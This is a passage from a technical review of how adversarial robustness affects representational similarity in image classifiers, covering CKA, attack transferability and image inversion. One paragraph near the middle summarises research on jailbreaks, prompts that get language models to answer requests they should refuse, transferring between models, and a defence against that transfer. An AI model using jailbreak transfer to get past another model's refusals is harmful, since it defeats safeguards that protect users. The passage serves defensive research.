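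Width helped accuracy a little. The narrowest robust network, WRN-28-1, had a clean accuracy of 82.4% and a robust accuracy of 42.9%, against 87.6% and 44.2% for WRN-28-10. (The paper's robust accuracies for WRN-28-10 at this budget range from 44.2% to 48.9%, so differences of a few points between networks mean little.)

### Distant layers become more alike

The heatmap of an ordinary network shows the bright squares of block structure. In a robust network with the same architecture and training data, the squares almost disappear and even distant layers resemble one another. The change grows with the budget, ε. Cianfarani and colleagues trained networks with ε at 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and the squares faded and then disappeared as ε rose.

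In a smaller network, Procrustes similarity and a variant of CCA showed the same trend as CKA. The trend also appeared in networks trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness, and in seven robust networks from a public leaderboard. Networks trained to withstand common corruptions, such as changes in weather or lighting, differed much less from ordinary ones, so the effect seems specific to adversarial robustness.

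Cianfarani and colleagues conclude that the layers of a robust network are less specialised. They suggest this is because adversarial training is a harder task, which leaves the network with less capacity relative to what it has to learn. If so, a wider network should regain its bright squares. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because widening brought the squares back only slightly at small budgets and made almost no difference at large ones, even when the width grew about tenfold.

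### Are robust layers really less specialised?

The bright squares may be weak evidence of specialisation. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found that a few images can produce the entire block structure. Most test images lay only a short way along a layer's largest direction of variation, but a few lay orders of magnitude further along it than the median image. These dominant images looked alike, all with blue backgrounds in one network and white ones in a copy trained from another random seed. When the researchers left out the most dominant 10% of images and recomputed CKA, the block structure vanished in all three networks they examined, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough.

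A few images can have this much influence because of how CKA weighs directions. It can be written as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda^X_i\,\lambda^Y_j\,\langle u^X_i,u^Y_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda^X_i)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda^Y_j)^2}}$$

where each λ is the variance along one principal component and each u lists the images' positions along that component, scaled to length 1. Suppose one direction accounts for half of the variance in each of two layers, and 20 equal directions share the other half. If the layers have the large direction in common and nothing else, their CKA is 400/420, or about 0.95. If a handful of images create that direction, leaving them out could bring the score close to 0.

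Another possible explanation for the fading squares is that adversarial training stops a few images from dominating the activations. Milder changes to training can do this. Randomly altering the colours of the training images reduced the block structure, and penalizing any layer in which a single direction explained more than 20% of the variance removed it without lowering accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues did not test adversarial training, so this explanation is a conjecture.

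It also doesn't directly explain why distant layers in robust networks become more alike, since leaving out dominant images makes the layers inside a square less alike. But one dominant direction running through the whole network could produce a heatmap that is bright almost everywhere. Procrustes similarity can't rule this out, because a few very large activations affect it too. A direct test would be to recompute a robust network's heatmap without the dominant images and check whether distant layers still look alike. Without such a test, "less specialised" describes the heatmap and may not describe what each layer does.

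Cianfarani and colleagues also looked for a link between the representations of robust networks and their lower clean accuracy. They split the sum in CKA into pairs of images from the same class and pairs from different classes. They expected same-class pairs to contribute less in robust networks, which would suggest that these networks group each class less tightly. Same-class pairs did contribute less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, but on ImageWoof they contributed much more in the robust network.

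### Robust and ordinary networks match poorly

When Cianfarani and colleagues compared a robust network with an ordinary one of the same architecture, CKA was low across the heatmap on all three datasets. Two ordinary networks also differ, so comparisons between networks with the same kind of training but different widths provide a rough reference point. On clean images, robust networks of different widths agreed closely in their early layers and diverged mainly in the last block, while ordinary networks showed the opposite pattern.

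On attacked images, two networks with the same kind of training generally had similar early layers, but a robust and an ordinary network diverged right after the first layer, even with identical architectures. Normal variation between networks is therefore unlikely to explain the poor match. Dominant images might still explain part of it, if the ordinary network has them and the robust one does not. A low CKA also does not show that one network's layers would be useless to the other, which model stitching could test.

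### Where an attack takes effect

CKA can also compare clean images with attacked versions of the same images inside a single network. In an ordinary network, the two sets have nearly the same representation in the early layers, up to a third of the network on ImageNette and ImageWoof. The similarity then falls close to zero by the last layer. In a robust network, the similarity stays high until roughly the last ten layers.

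The attack must also change the early layers' activations in an ordinary network, because each layer computes its activations from those before it. The change there is probably too small for CKA to detect, and later layers amplify it. Ding and colleagues found with BERT that CKA can miss changes outside the directions of highest variance, even when those changes matter for the task.

An attack can also succeed when similarity is high. In the robust WRN-28-10, attacks lower accuracy from 87.6% to 44.2%, although the representations in most layers barely change.

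Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, extended these comparisons to networks that learn without labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same image and different representations to different images. A simple classifier then learns the labels from those representations. The researchers trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using this method, a version of it that treats all images of one class as matches, and ordinary supervised learning.

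The results resembled those of Cianfarani and colleagues. After standard training, clean and attacked representations differed sharply near the end of the network under all three methods. After adversarial training, they stayed similar, and distant layers became more alike. Networks trained by different methods also became more similar to each other, which is relevant to whether robust networks converge on a single representation.

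One network was a partial exception to this pattern. Ghofrani and colleagues trained it adversarially without labels, froze it and then added a classifier. The similarity between its representations of clean and attacked images dipped in the middle layers, and it was less robust than the networks trained with labels. When the team trained the whole network further on attacked images with labels, the dip shrank and the network became the most robust of all.

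Ghofrani and colleagues conclude that making clean and attacked representations more similar improves robustness, especially near the end of the network. As further evidence, they show that a larger training budget increases this similarity in the late layers. But the larger budget changes the whole network, so the experiment can't show that the similarity causes the robustness. Some connection between the two is also expected near the output, because the classifier takes the last layer as input, and an attack that barely changes that layer will usually barely change the prediction. The dip in the middle layers is more informative because it doesn't follow from the definitions.

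### Late layers drift as the network overfits

Cianfarani and colleagues tracked how representations develop by comparing each layer after every epoch (one pass through the training data) with the same layer after the 100th and final epoch. The first two of WRN-28-10's three blocks were close to their final state after ten epochs, with or without adversarial training. The last block of the robust network took longer and changed abruptly from one epoch to the next.

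Much of this instability coincided with overfitting. After about 30 epochs, the loss on attacked validation images began to rise while the training loss kept falling. The representations in the late layers then changed, while those in the early layers stayed the same. By the end of training, the network classified 98.2% of attacked training images correctly but only 44.2% of attacked test images.

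Results from other networks also link overfitting to instability. The narrowest network barely overfitted, with robust accuracies of 50.9% in training and 42.9% on held-out images, and its layers were stable at every budget. The drift disappeared with TRADES. At ε = 16/255, however, instability began earlier in training and reached earlier layers, so overfitting may not be the only cause.

Cianfarani and colleagues also tested whether the scores could guide training. They froze the first block of a WRN-28-5 at different epochs and kept training the rest. Freezing it after two epochs limited robust accuracy to about 43%. Freezing it later improved accuracy, up to a plateau of 46–47% around epoch 20. The layers in that block, as measured by CKA, settled at about the same time, so in this case the similarity score did indicate when a block no longer needed training. They also suggest regularizing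 the late layers more strongly to reduce overfitting, but they do not test this.

### Networks trained against different attacks

A network can be robust to one kind of attack and not to another. Cianfarani and colleagues trained a separate WRN-28-10 network against each of five kinds. The two accuracies below are for clean images and for images altered by the attack that the network trained against.

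| Attack | What it changes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | pixels, with a limit on each | 86.4% | 46.3% |
| ℓ2 | pixels, with a limit on the total change | 86.5% | 45.8% |
| JPEG | the compressed form of the image | 84.7% | 45.5% |
| Gabor | adds patterned noise | 93.1% | 92.5% |
| Snow | adds simulated snowfall | 90.2% | 67.4% |

A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks and one trained against ℓ2 attacks were almost as similar as two networks trained against the same attack. The JPEG network was closer to the ℓ∞ network than the Gabor and Snow networks were. This makes sense because the JPEG attack also limits the size of each change, but it applies the limit to the compressed image. More surprisingly, the Snow network was most similar to the Gabor network, although the two attacks look very different.

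The Snow and Gabor networks may be similar because these attacks are the weakest and changed the network least. But even the smallest training budgets left the final layer quite different from that of an ordinary network. The networks generally became less similar as budgets rose, particularly in deeper layers. Cianfarani and colleagues suggest that training one network against several attacks may therefore require explicit constraints on its representations.

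Clean and attacked images had similar representations in every robust network except the one trained against Snow. That network still classified 67.4% of attacked images correctly, compared with 46.3% for the ℓ∞ network. Similarity between the representations of clean and attacked images therefore does not reliably show which network better resists the attack it was trained against.

### Does similarity predict whether an attack transfers?

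An attack transfers when an image altered to fool one network, the source, also fools another, the target. Attackers rely on this when they cannot access the target's weights. If networks with similar representations have similar weaknesses, CKA might predict which attacks will transfer.

Cianfarani and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer between Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy of four target networks on clean images and on attacks made against a robust or an ordinary WRN-28-10.

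| Images | Robust target, width 1 | Robust target, width 5 | Ordinary target, width 1 | Ordinary target, width 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82% | 86% | 91% | 95% |
| Attacks on the robust network | 64% | 63% | 73% | 79% |
| Attacks on the ordinary network | 82% | 84% | 15% | 4% |

Cianfarani and colleagues say that attacks transfer extremely poorly from robust to ordinary networks, and they attribute this to the sharp drop in CKA after the first layer. Attacks crafted on the robust network lower accuracy from its clean level by 16 to 18 percentage points on ordinary targets and 18 to 23 on robust targets. These drops are similar even though the robust networks have much more similar early layers, which makes their account less convincing.

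Attacks built against the ordinary network barely affect the robust targets, while attacks built against the robust network do some harm to the ordinary ones. CKA cannot account for this difference because it gives a pair of networks the same score in both directions if the images are the same.

Transfer from robust networks can also be much stronger. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested larger and more varied networks on ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255 and an attack designed to transfer between architectures. Attacks generated on robust networks reduced the accuracy of ordinary targets to 26.6%, compared with 32.9% for attacks generated on ordinary networks. For robust targets, the figures were 13.2% and 48.1%. Cianfarani and colleagues used different datasets, budgets, attacks and ranges of architectures, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.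 Awad and colleagues did not measure CKA.

The most direct test of CKA found no consistent relationship between networks' similarity and how well attacks transfer between them. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared 20 image classifiers using 14 attacks, counting targeted and untargeted versions separately. (A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong class.) For each source network and attack, they correlated the source's CKA similarity to each other network with the attack's success rate on that network, using four correlation measures, including Pearson and Spearman.

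Some correlations exceeded 0.8, but the underlying data did not support them. For attacks made on AlexNet, for example, some of the highest correlations came from success rates that differed by only 0.07. There was no correlation for ResNet and RegNet sources, and no attack had a consistent correlation across all sources. Restricting CKA to layers at similar depths did not help.

This does not prove that similarity is irrelevant. A real relationship would be hard to detect because the CKA scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and most attacks had nearly the same success rate on every target. It is also odd that most of the transferred attacks succeeded 89–94% of the time, while attacks on the network they were made for succeeded only 87% of the time on average.

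Klause and Bunzel had more success with a decision tree, which predicts a value through a series of yes-or-no splits. For targeted black-box attacks, which use only the source network's outputs, 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the true success rate. But when they included all targeted attacks, only 8% were that close, and the tree did slightly worse than always guessing the average. The tree also received the number of layers in each network. With only 20 networks, that number can largely identify them, so the tree may have learned how vulnerable particular networks are instead of how similarity affects transfer.

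This matters because *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) bases a testing procedure on these results. It recommends testing a network with attacks made on other networks, including some whose CKA with it is at least about 0.55 and some whose CKA is at most about 0.35. Using varied source networks is sensible, but there is little evidence that these thresholds separate dangerous sources from harmless ones.

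Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) used attack transfer itself to measure similarity among 69 ImageNet classifiers in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*. For each pair of networks, they took images that both classify correctly, attacked each network, and averaged the percentage of attacks that fooled the other. The similarity score is the natural logarithm of that average. Copies of ResNet-50 trained from different random seeds scored 4.23, which corresponds to about 69% of attacks transferring. The average across all 69 architectures was 2.73, or about 15%. The score reflects shared weaknesses directly, but averaging the two directions of attack would hide the asymmetry between robust and ordinary networks.

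A proof by Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, shows why CKA and transfer need not go together. Take a network that computes $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, where φ(x) is its last hidden representation and w holds the output weights. Transform the representation with any invertible matrix Q and adjust the output weights to compensate:

$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{\top}w,\qquad \tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$$

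The two networks give the same output for every input, so any attack on the input that fools one also fools the other. Their CKA can still be well below 1. For example, it is 0.78 between the first network in the four-input example and its copy with a tripled cat-dog neuron.

The result is different for an attack that changes the hidden activations instead of the input. If Q is a random rotation, CKA is exactly 1 because it ignores rotations, but the change that most harms the first network has little effect on the second. For a layer with H neurons, the expected size of this effect is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the harm to the first network, or 3.5% for 512 neurons, and it is as likely to help as to harm. Such an attack transfers only if the directions in the two representations line up, which CKA does not measure.

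Gupta and colleagues saw the same contrast in ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Attacks on the input images worked almost as well on the other classifiers as on the one they were made for, but attacks on hidden layers mostly failed to transfer, except occasionally in the first layer.

There is some evidence of a relationship in language models, though with a different similarity measure. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) studies jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. It reports that a jailbreak's strength on one model better predicts its success on another when the two models' representations have more nearest neighbours in common. *AnchorRep* (2026) proposes a defence based on a similar idea. It trains a model to lower its CKA with another model on harmful prompts, so that attacks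 made on the other model no longer work on it. However, training could lower the score without removing the shared weakness. Davari and colleagues changed CKA dramatically while leaving a network's accuracy almost unchanged, so the defence has to be judged by whether attacks stop transferring.

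## Do two networks ignore the same changes to an input?

Suppose one network recognises cats by their ears and another by their tails. Most photographs of cats show both, so the two networks respond to the same pictures and get a high similarity score despite relying on different features. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, argue that features that occur together within an image make similarity scores significantly too high.

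On four photographs, two of cats and two of boats, the ear network's one neuron has activations (1, 1, 0, 0) and so does the tail network's, so their CKA is 1. No other similarity measure can tell the networks apart on these photographs either, because the activations are identical. We need images that have ears or a tail but not both, such as a boat with a cat's tail.

### How image inversion works

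Image inversion produces such images by altering a photograph until a network represents it almost as it represents a different one. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, used this form of it to build training data:

1. Choose a target image, such as a cat, and record the network's activations for it in the last hidden layer. The final classifier receives only these activations.
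2. Choose a seed image, such as a boat.
3. Measure the distance between the network's representations of the seed and the target.
4. Work out how each pixel of the seed affects this distance, and change the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces it. The network's weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the distance is close to zero.

Klabunde and colleagues divide the distance by the length of the target's representation, so the search minimizes

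$$\min_{s}\;\frac{\lVert f(s)-f(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert f(x)\rVert_2}$$

where x is the target, s the altered seed and f the network up to its last hidden layer. With the tail network, adding a tail to the boat reduces this quantity and adding ears does nothing, so the result is a boat with a tail.

The target would be a perfect solution, but it would also restore the ears. Gradient descent doesn't reach the target because it starts at the seed and makes only local changes that reduce the distance. Ilyas and colleagues assume that features the network doesn't use stay as they were in the seed.

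The choice of seed matters for the same reason. If the seed for a cat image were always another cat image, it would already contain cat features such as ears. Ilyas and colleagues therefore draw the seed independently of the target's class, while Klabunde and colleagues draw it from a different class.

In the four-photograph example, suppose the targets are cat, cat, boat, boat and the seeds are cat, boat, cat, boat. After inversion through the tail network, the tail neuron still gives (1, 1, 0, 0), but the ear neuron gives (1, 0, 1, 0) and the CKA falls to 0. If each seed had to come from a different class than its target, the ear neuron would give (0, 0, 1, 1), and the CKA would return to 1 because it counts a perfect reversal as a perfect match. With ten equally common classes, the same two neurons would score about 0.01 under this rule, so it does no harm on a real dataset.

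Klabunde and colleagues inverted images through ordinary and robust networks of two ImageNet architectures, VGG-16 and DenseNet-161. With ordinary networks, the result looked almost exactly like the seed, but with robust ones it contained visible parts of the target. When the target was a fish against a dark background, the fins and texture appeared but the background did not. Like Jones and colleagues, Klabunde and colleagues found that networks agree more on inverted images as their robustness increases.

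### A score for shared invariance

A network is invariant to a change in its input if its representation stays the same. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) point out that robustness researchers usually test whether a network ignores changes that people would ignore. They instead test whether it ignores changes that a second network ignores.

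Their score is called STIR, for Similarity Through Inverted Representations. Take a reference network m₁, a second network m₂ and a set of images X. For each image, start from random pixels and invert through m₁. This gives a new set X′ that m₁ represents almost exactly like X. Then compare the second network's representations of the two sets:

$$\mathrm{STIR}(m_2\,|\,m_1)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{X'}\mathrm{CKA}\big(m_2(X),\,m_2(X')\big)$$

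The sum runs over k repetitions. Both representations come from the same network, unlike in an ordinary comparison. If m₂ also ignores the changes that turned X into X′, the score is close to 1.

The score depends on which network is the reference. As an extreme example, a network that gives the same output for every input ignores every change that a normal network ignores, but it also ignores changes that the normal network responds to. Ordinary CKA can't capture this difference.

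Nanda and colleagues tested STIR on ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They used 1,000 training images and the last hidden layer, and averaged over five runs. The robust networks were trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1. In the first two rows, the networks differ only in their random starting weights. The ranges there cover both directions.

| Reference network | Second network | STIR | CKA on original images | Same prediction on inverted images |
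|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.56–0.61 | 0.97 | 35–52% |
| Robust | Robust | 0.93–0.94 | 0.94 | 89–90% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 0.51 | 0.54 | 56% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 0.41 | 0.54 | 14% |

The two ordinary networks are nearly the same when compared by CKA alone, but they often disagree about altered images that one of them represents just like the originals. The two robust networks agree on both the original and the altered images.

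STIR was also higher when the more robust network was the reference. To check this, Nanda and colleagues added a network trained against a weaker, one-step attack. Its robust accuracy was 34.6%, compared with 51.5% for the usual ten-step training and 0% for an ordinary network. The difference appeared in all three pairings, with scores of 0.93 against 0.86, 0.51 against 0.41, and 0.52 against 0.34. Nanda and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks have "bad" invariances that robust networks lack.

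Another check is less convincing. They searched for images that one network represents like the original and a second represents differently, and took the size of the change needed as a sign of how much the two networks share. The average change was about 8.6 for two ordinary networks and 16 to 17 for two robust ones. For an ordinary network paired with a robust one, it was 7.4 in one direction and 19.3 in the other, and STIR was lower in the direction with the larger change. The change was large whenever the second network was robust and small whenever it was ordinary, so it probably measures how hard it is to change that network's representation.

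### Depth, data and architecture

When two ordinary networks differ only in their starting weights, their early layers share more invariances than their late ones. Nanda and colleagues found this for both ResNet-18 and VGG-16. In robust networks, STIR was similarly high at every depth.

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes a property of layered networks that may help explain the decline. If a layer gives two inputs the same activations, every later layer does too. The set of images that a network treats as equivalent can therefore grow with depth but never shrink, which leaves more room for two networks to differ.

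The decline was steeper between a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. STIR dropped further than CKA and was almost zero in the final layers, where the two networks separate different sets of classes. Adversarial training raised STIR substantially in every layer, even though the networks still learned from different data.

Nanda and colleagues also trained a series of networks on 5,000 to 45,000 images, in steps of 5,000. Consecutive networks generally shared more invariances as the training sets grew, though the gains levelled off. The researchers suggest that such a comparison could show whether an updated network still ignores the same input changes as the deployed version it replaces.

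They also compared ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-16 and VGG-19. The ResNets shared many invariances with one another under either kind of training, but VGGs and ResNets did so mainly after adversarial training. This may be because a ResNet's shortcut connections carry early features, which tend to be similar across networks, through to the last layers, though Nanda and colleagues did not test this.

### Equal robustness, different invariances

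Equally robust networks don't all ignore the same changes to an input. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training (AT), with TRADES, and with MART, a variant that treats misclassified images differently. The three networks had similar clean and robust accuracy, but STIR between them was only about 0.5 across the layers, with AT and TRADES closer than the other pairs. Two networks trained with AT scored about 0.93, so different starting weights can't explain the gap.

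Nanda and colleagues conclude that the three methods achieve robustness in very different ways. That may be too general, because the scores were much higher for VGG-16, where only AT and MART stood out as less similar. They also give two values, 0.1 and 1.0, for the setting that balances accuracy against robustness in TRADES and MART, so it is unclear exactly which networks they compared.

There is other evidence that robust accuracy doesn't determine what a network ignores. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021), Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues inverted images through a robust ResNet-18 and a robust VGG-16 with nearly equal robust accuracy (50.9% and 48.4%). They asked people whether each inverted image looked more like the target or the seed. People chose the target for 96% of the ResNet's images and only 39% of the VGG's.

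Feather and colleagues similarly found that two modified versions of the classifier AlexNet resisted attacks about equally well, but people recognised one version's inverted images much more often than the other's. Among a large set of adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and the recognisability of inverted images was only 0.31, which was not statistically significant.

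### Which images does the search find?

A network may give many images almost the same representation as a target image, and each inversion finds only one of them, so the result depends on the search. The random starting pixels seem to have little effect, since the standard deviation of STIR over five runs was at most 0.023 in the table's comparisons. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues also found that other starting points made little difference.

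The objective of the search matters far more. Researchers often add a second term R to it:

$$\frac{\lVert f(s)-f(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert f(x)\rVert_2}+\lambda R(s)$$

R can favour either smooth, natural-looking images or images that look unlike the target. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues tried both and used an automatic measure of visual similarity to count how many inverted images looked closer to the target than to the seed.

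| CIFAR-10 network | No extra term | R favours natural-looking images | R favours images unlike the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-18 | 63% | 79% | 0.3% |
| Robust VGG-16 | 0.3% | 41% | 1% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0% | 21% | 1% |

They recommend leaving out the extra term when comparing networks, because it can make almost any network look poorly aligned with human vision, or make an ordinary network look better aligned than it is.

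STIR also has a worst-case version, which searches for images that the reference network represents like the originals and the second network represents as differently as possible. It scored between 0.05 and 0.10 for every pair in the first table, including the two robust networks. Such images evidently exist for every pair, but the scores don't measure how common they are. The low scores also imply that small-sample bias in STIR is much smaller than the formula for unrelated random matrices predicts. That formula gives a CKA of 0.34 for 1,000 images and the 512 neurons in ResNet-18's last hidden layer.

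The measured agreement between networks also depends on the optimiser. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches without gradients and finds equivalent images that lie much further from the original than those found by gradient descent. For late layers of ordinary networks, other networks also recognise these images far more often than the gradient-descent ones. The low agreement between ordinary networks may therefore be partly due to the kind of image that gradient descent finds. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample a network's equivalent images evenly.

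Many inverted images are also unlike anything in the training data. Feather and colleagues started from noise, and many of their images from late layers of ordinary networks still resembled noise. Other networks generally failed to recognise them. Networks are likely to disagree on such inputs because many different functions fit the same training data, so this disagreement may be a poor guide to how they handle photographs. The disagreement matters more when an attacker can choose the input. It is not inevitable, since other networks recognised the inverted images of adversarially trained networks more often. Feather and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial training removes invariances peculiar to one network.

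One way to get more natural images is to train a generator to do the inversion. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion* (2021) trains one to reconstruct images from a classifier's logits. For a robust classifier, the reconstructions can pass for the originals at a quick glance. However, a generator can add plausible details that the classifier's output does not contain. Feather and colleagues have a similar objection to natural-image constraints, which can hide how much a network's invariances differ from human ones.

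Inversion by gradient descent takes a lot of compute. Feather and colleagues ran 24,000 steps per image, so inverting 1,000 images takes 24 million forward and backward passes, while ordinary CKA needs only 1,000 forward passes through each network. The search can also fail, so they kept a generated image only if its activations matched the target's far better than the activations of randomly paired images matched each other, and if the network put it in the same class as the target.

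In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) optimised each image for 40,000 steps to match several networks at once, switching networks every ten steps. Images made with a single network became unrecognisable at late layers, but those made with several ordinary convolutional networks stayed recognisable. These networks therefore share useful invariances that a search through one network can miss. The method did not work for a group of ordinary vision transformers.

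### Is the asymmetry about the pair?

A low STIR in one direction could reflect a mismatch between two particular networks, or it could mean that one network's inverted images transfer badly to every other network. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, separate these possibilities using 80 image classifiers from 15 architecture families. They fitted each classifier to predict brain activity in people looking at photographs. For each family, they made images that left its predictions almost unchanged and measured how much the other families' predictions changed.

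This change was measured directly, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the average difference between two unrelated photographs. This measure is stricter than CKA, which STIR uses and which can give a perfect score even if every activation has changed. The average change was 0.09 within a family and 0.41 between families.

If T is the table of transfer scores, with the family that made the images in the rows and the family that judged them in the columns, it splits into two parts:

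$$S=\frac{T+T^{\top}}{2},\qquad A=\frac{T-T^{\top}}{2}$$

S is the average of the STIR scores in the two directions, and A is half the difference between them. For the robust and ordinary ResNet-18, the scores are 0.51 and 0.41, so S is 0.46 and A is 0.05.

General tendencies of each family accounted for 83% of the variation in S and 91% of the variation in A. The remainder was specific to particular pairs. It was small but reproducible, and including it reduced the error in predicting transfer for new images by 6.4%. So the asymmetry arose mostly because some families generally produce images that transfer well or generally tolerate other families' images. If the same is true of STIR, the higher scores with a robust reference may reflect how widely a robust network's inverted images transfer more than what that network shares with the one it is compared with.

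## Do robust networks all learn the same representation?

If images inverted through a robust network transfer widely, robust networks may all rely on much the same features. The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained for the same task learn the same features, whatever their architecture or starting weights. In *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all*, Jones and colleagues propose a modified universality hypothesis, which limits the claim to networks under a strong enough constraint, such as robustness.

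*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had already suggested a reason to expect this. The same images can contain many fragile patterns alongside a single robust one, and each may predict the class equally well. Two ordinary networks can therefore learn different fragile patterns while sharing the robust one. If adversarial training makes networks drop the fragile patterns, the patterns that remain should be mostly shared.

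### Nine architectures on ImageNet

*A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) compares the last hidden layers of nine architectures trained on ImageNet. On ordinary validation images, CKA between different architectures averaged 0.67. The team then inverted images through one network of each pair, using 2,000 steps of gradient descent per image. CKA on the inverted images was much lower, so much of the 0.67 came from features that occur together in photographs rather than features that both networks use.

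Robust training raised the scores on inverted images. As an architecture became more robust, it became more similar to every other architecture, including ordinary networks.

The overlap between robust and ordinary networks was asymmetric. Jones and colleagues conclude that representations of robust networks are highly entangled with those of ordinary ones. Suppose a robust network recognises cats by their ears, and an ordinary network uses both ears and a faint texture in the fur. Inverting an image of a cat through the robust network adds ears, which the ordinary network also responds to, but inverting it through the ordinary network may add mostly texture, which the robust network does not respond to.

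Robustness may not always make a network more similar to ordinary ones. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 shared fewer invariances with a robust ResNet-18 than with another ordinary one. Those networks had the same architecture, so robustness may increase similarity only between different architectures, where ordinary networks have less in common.

Jones suggests that studying one robust network could reveal something about every other network. To support that claim, similarity scores between architectures would have to rise with robustness and come close to the scores between two copies of the same network trained from different seeds.

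### Frame CKA compares small changes to one image

A variant of CKA shows a similar trend without inverting any images. Kvinge, Jorgenson and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames*, start from a single image and make 19 small changes to it, such as a slight rotation, a blur or a shift in brightness. For each change they calculate how a layer's activations respond:

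$$d_j=\frac{f(x_j)-f(x)}{t}$$

Here x is the image, $x_j$ is the image after the j-th change, t is the size of that change, and f is the network up to the chosen layer. Each network's 19 responses form the rows of a matrix, and frame CKA is the ordinary CKA between two networks' matrices.

This can separate features that occur together in photographs. The ear network and the tail network from the earlier example have a CKA of 1 on ordinary photographs. But if one of the 19 changes affects only the ears, another only the tail, and the rest neither, the two networks' frame CKA is 1/18², or about 0.003.

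Kvinge and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of ε = 5 to two others trained at ε = 0.1 and ε = 3. Frame CKA was higher for the network trained at ε = 3. They describe this as similarity between architectures increasing with robustness, but all of the networks were ResNet-50s. The budgets 3 and 5 are also closer together than 0.1 and 5, so the result may only mean that similar training produces similar networks. They also compared the ε = 5 network with itself, where matching layers score 1 by definition.

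The scores are also hard to interpret because each comes from matrices with only 19 rows. The bias formula given earlier predicts a CKA of 0.99 for two unrelated random matrices with this few rows and 2,048 columns, the width of ResNet-50's last hidden layer. The real bias must be lower, since the scores differed between networks, but frame CKA offers only modest support for the hypothesis.

### The trend depends on the dataset

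Klabunde and colleagues tested the hypothesis more broadly in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*. They trained or downloaded convolutional networks for three datasets, with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3. For CIFAR-10 they stopped at 1 because its images are small. They compared last-hidden-layer representations only between networks trained on the same data with the same budget.

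They used CKA, Procrustes similarity, nearest-neighbour overlap (Jaccard) and Representation Topology Divergence (RTD). RTD compares the topology of two representations, such as how their points form clusters and loops, and adds up the mismatches. It has no fixed scale, so it can show a trend but not whether two networks are similar in absolute terms.

| Dataset | Architectures | Clean accuracy at the largest ε | Does similarity rise with ε on ordinary images? | On inverted images? |
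|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 7 | 53–70% | Yes, on all four measures | Yes |
| ImageNet100 (100 of its classes) | 4 | 66–76% | Only on Jaccard | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 57–86% | Only on Jaccard | Yes |

The ImageNet results support Jones and colleagues, and they don't depend on using CKA, though some of the other measures gave lower absolute similarity than the earlier work reported. On the other two datasets, the trend for ordinary images disappeared on every measure except Jaccard.

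These failures may have different causes. On ImageNet100, the networks were already similar on ordinary images, which left less room for robustness to increase the scores. Four architectures also give only six pairs at each budget, so a moderate trend would be hard to detect.

On CIFAR-10, similarity was low, and some of the networks were poor classifiers. The ordinary ResNeXt-50 and Wide ResNet-50-4 classified only about 82% of test images correctly, while Cianfarani and colleagues' ordinary Wide ResNet reached 94.9%. Klabunde and colleagues used almost the same training settings for CIFAR-10 as for ImageNet, which may not suit the smaller dataset. At ε = 1, clean accuracy ranged from 57% for ResNeXt-50 to 86% for ResNet-18. Networks that differ this much in accuracy are unlikely to have the same representation, whether or not robustness tends to make networks alike.

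The results for inverted images are more consistent. Similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets, even among the uneven CIFAR-10 networks. The most plausible explanation is that robust networks come to rely on more similar features. A similarity score can fail to reflect this change on ordinary photographs, where many features occur together.

### Robust networks agree less often

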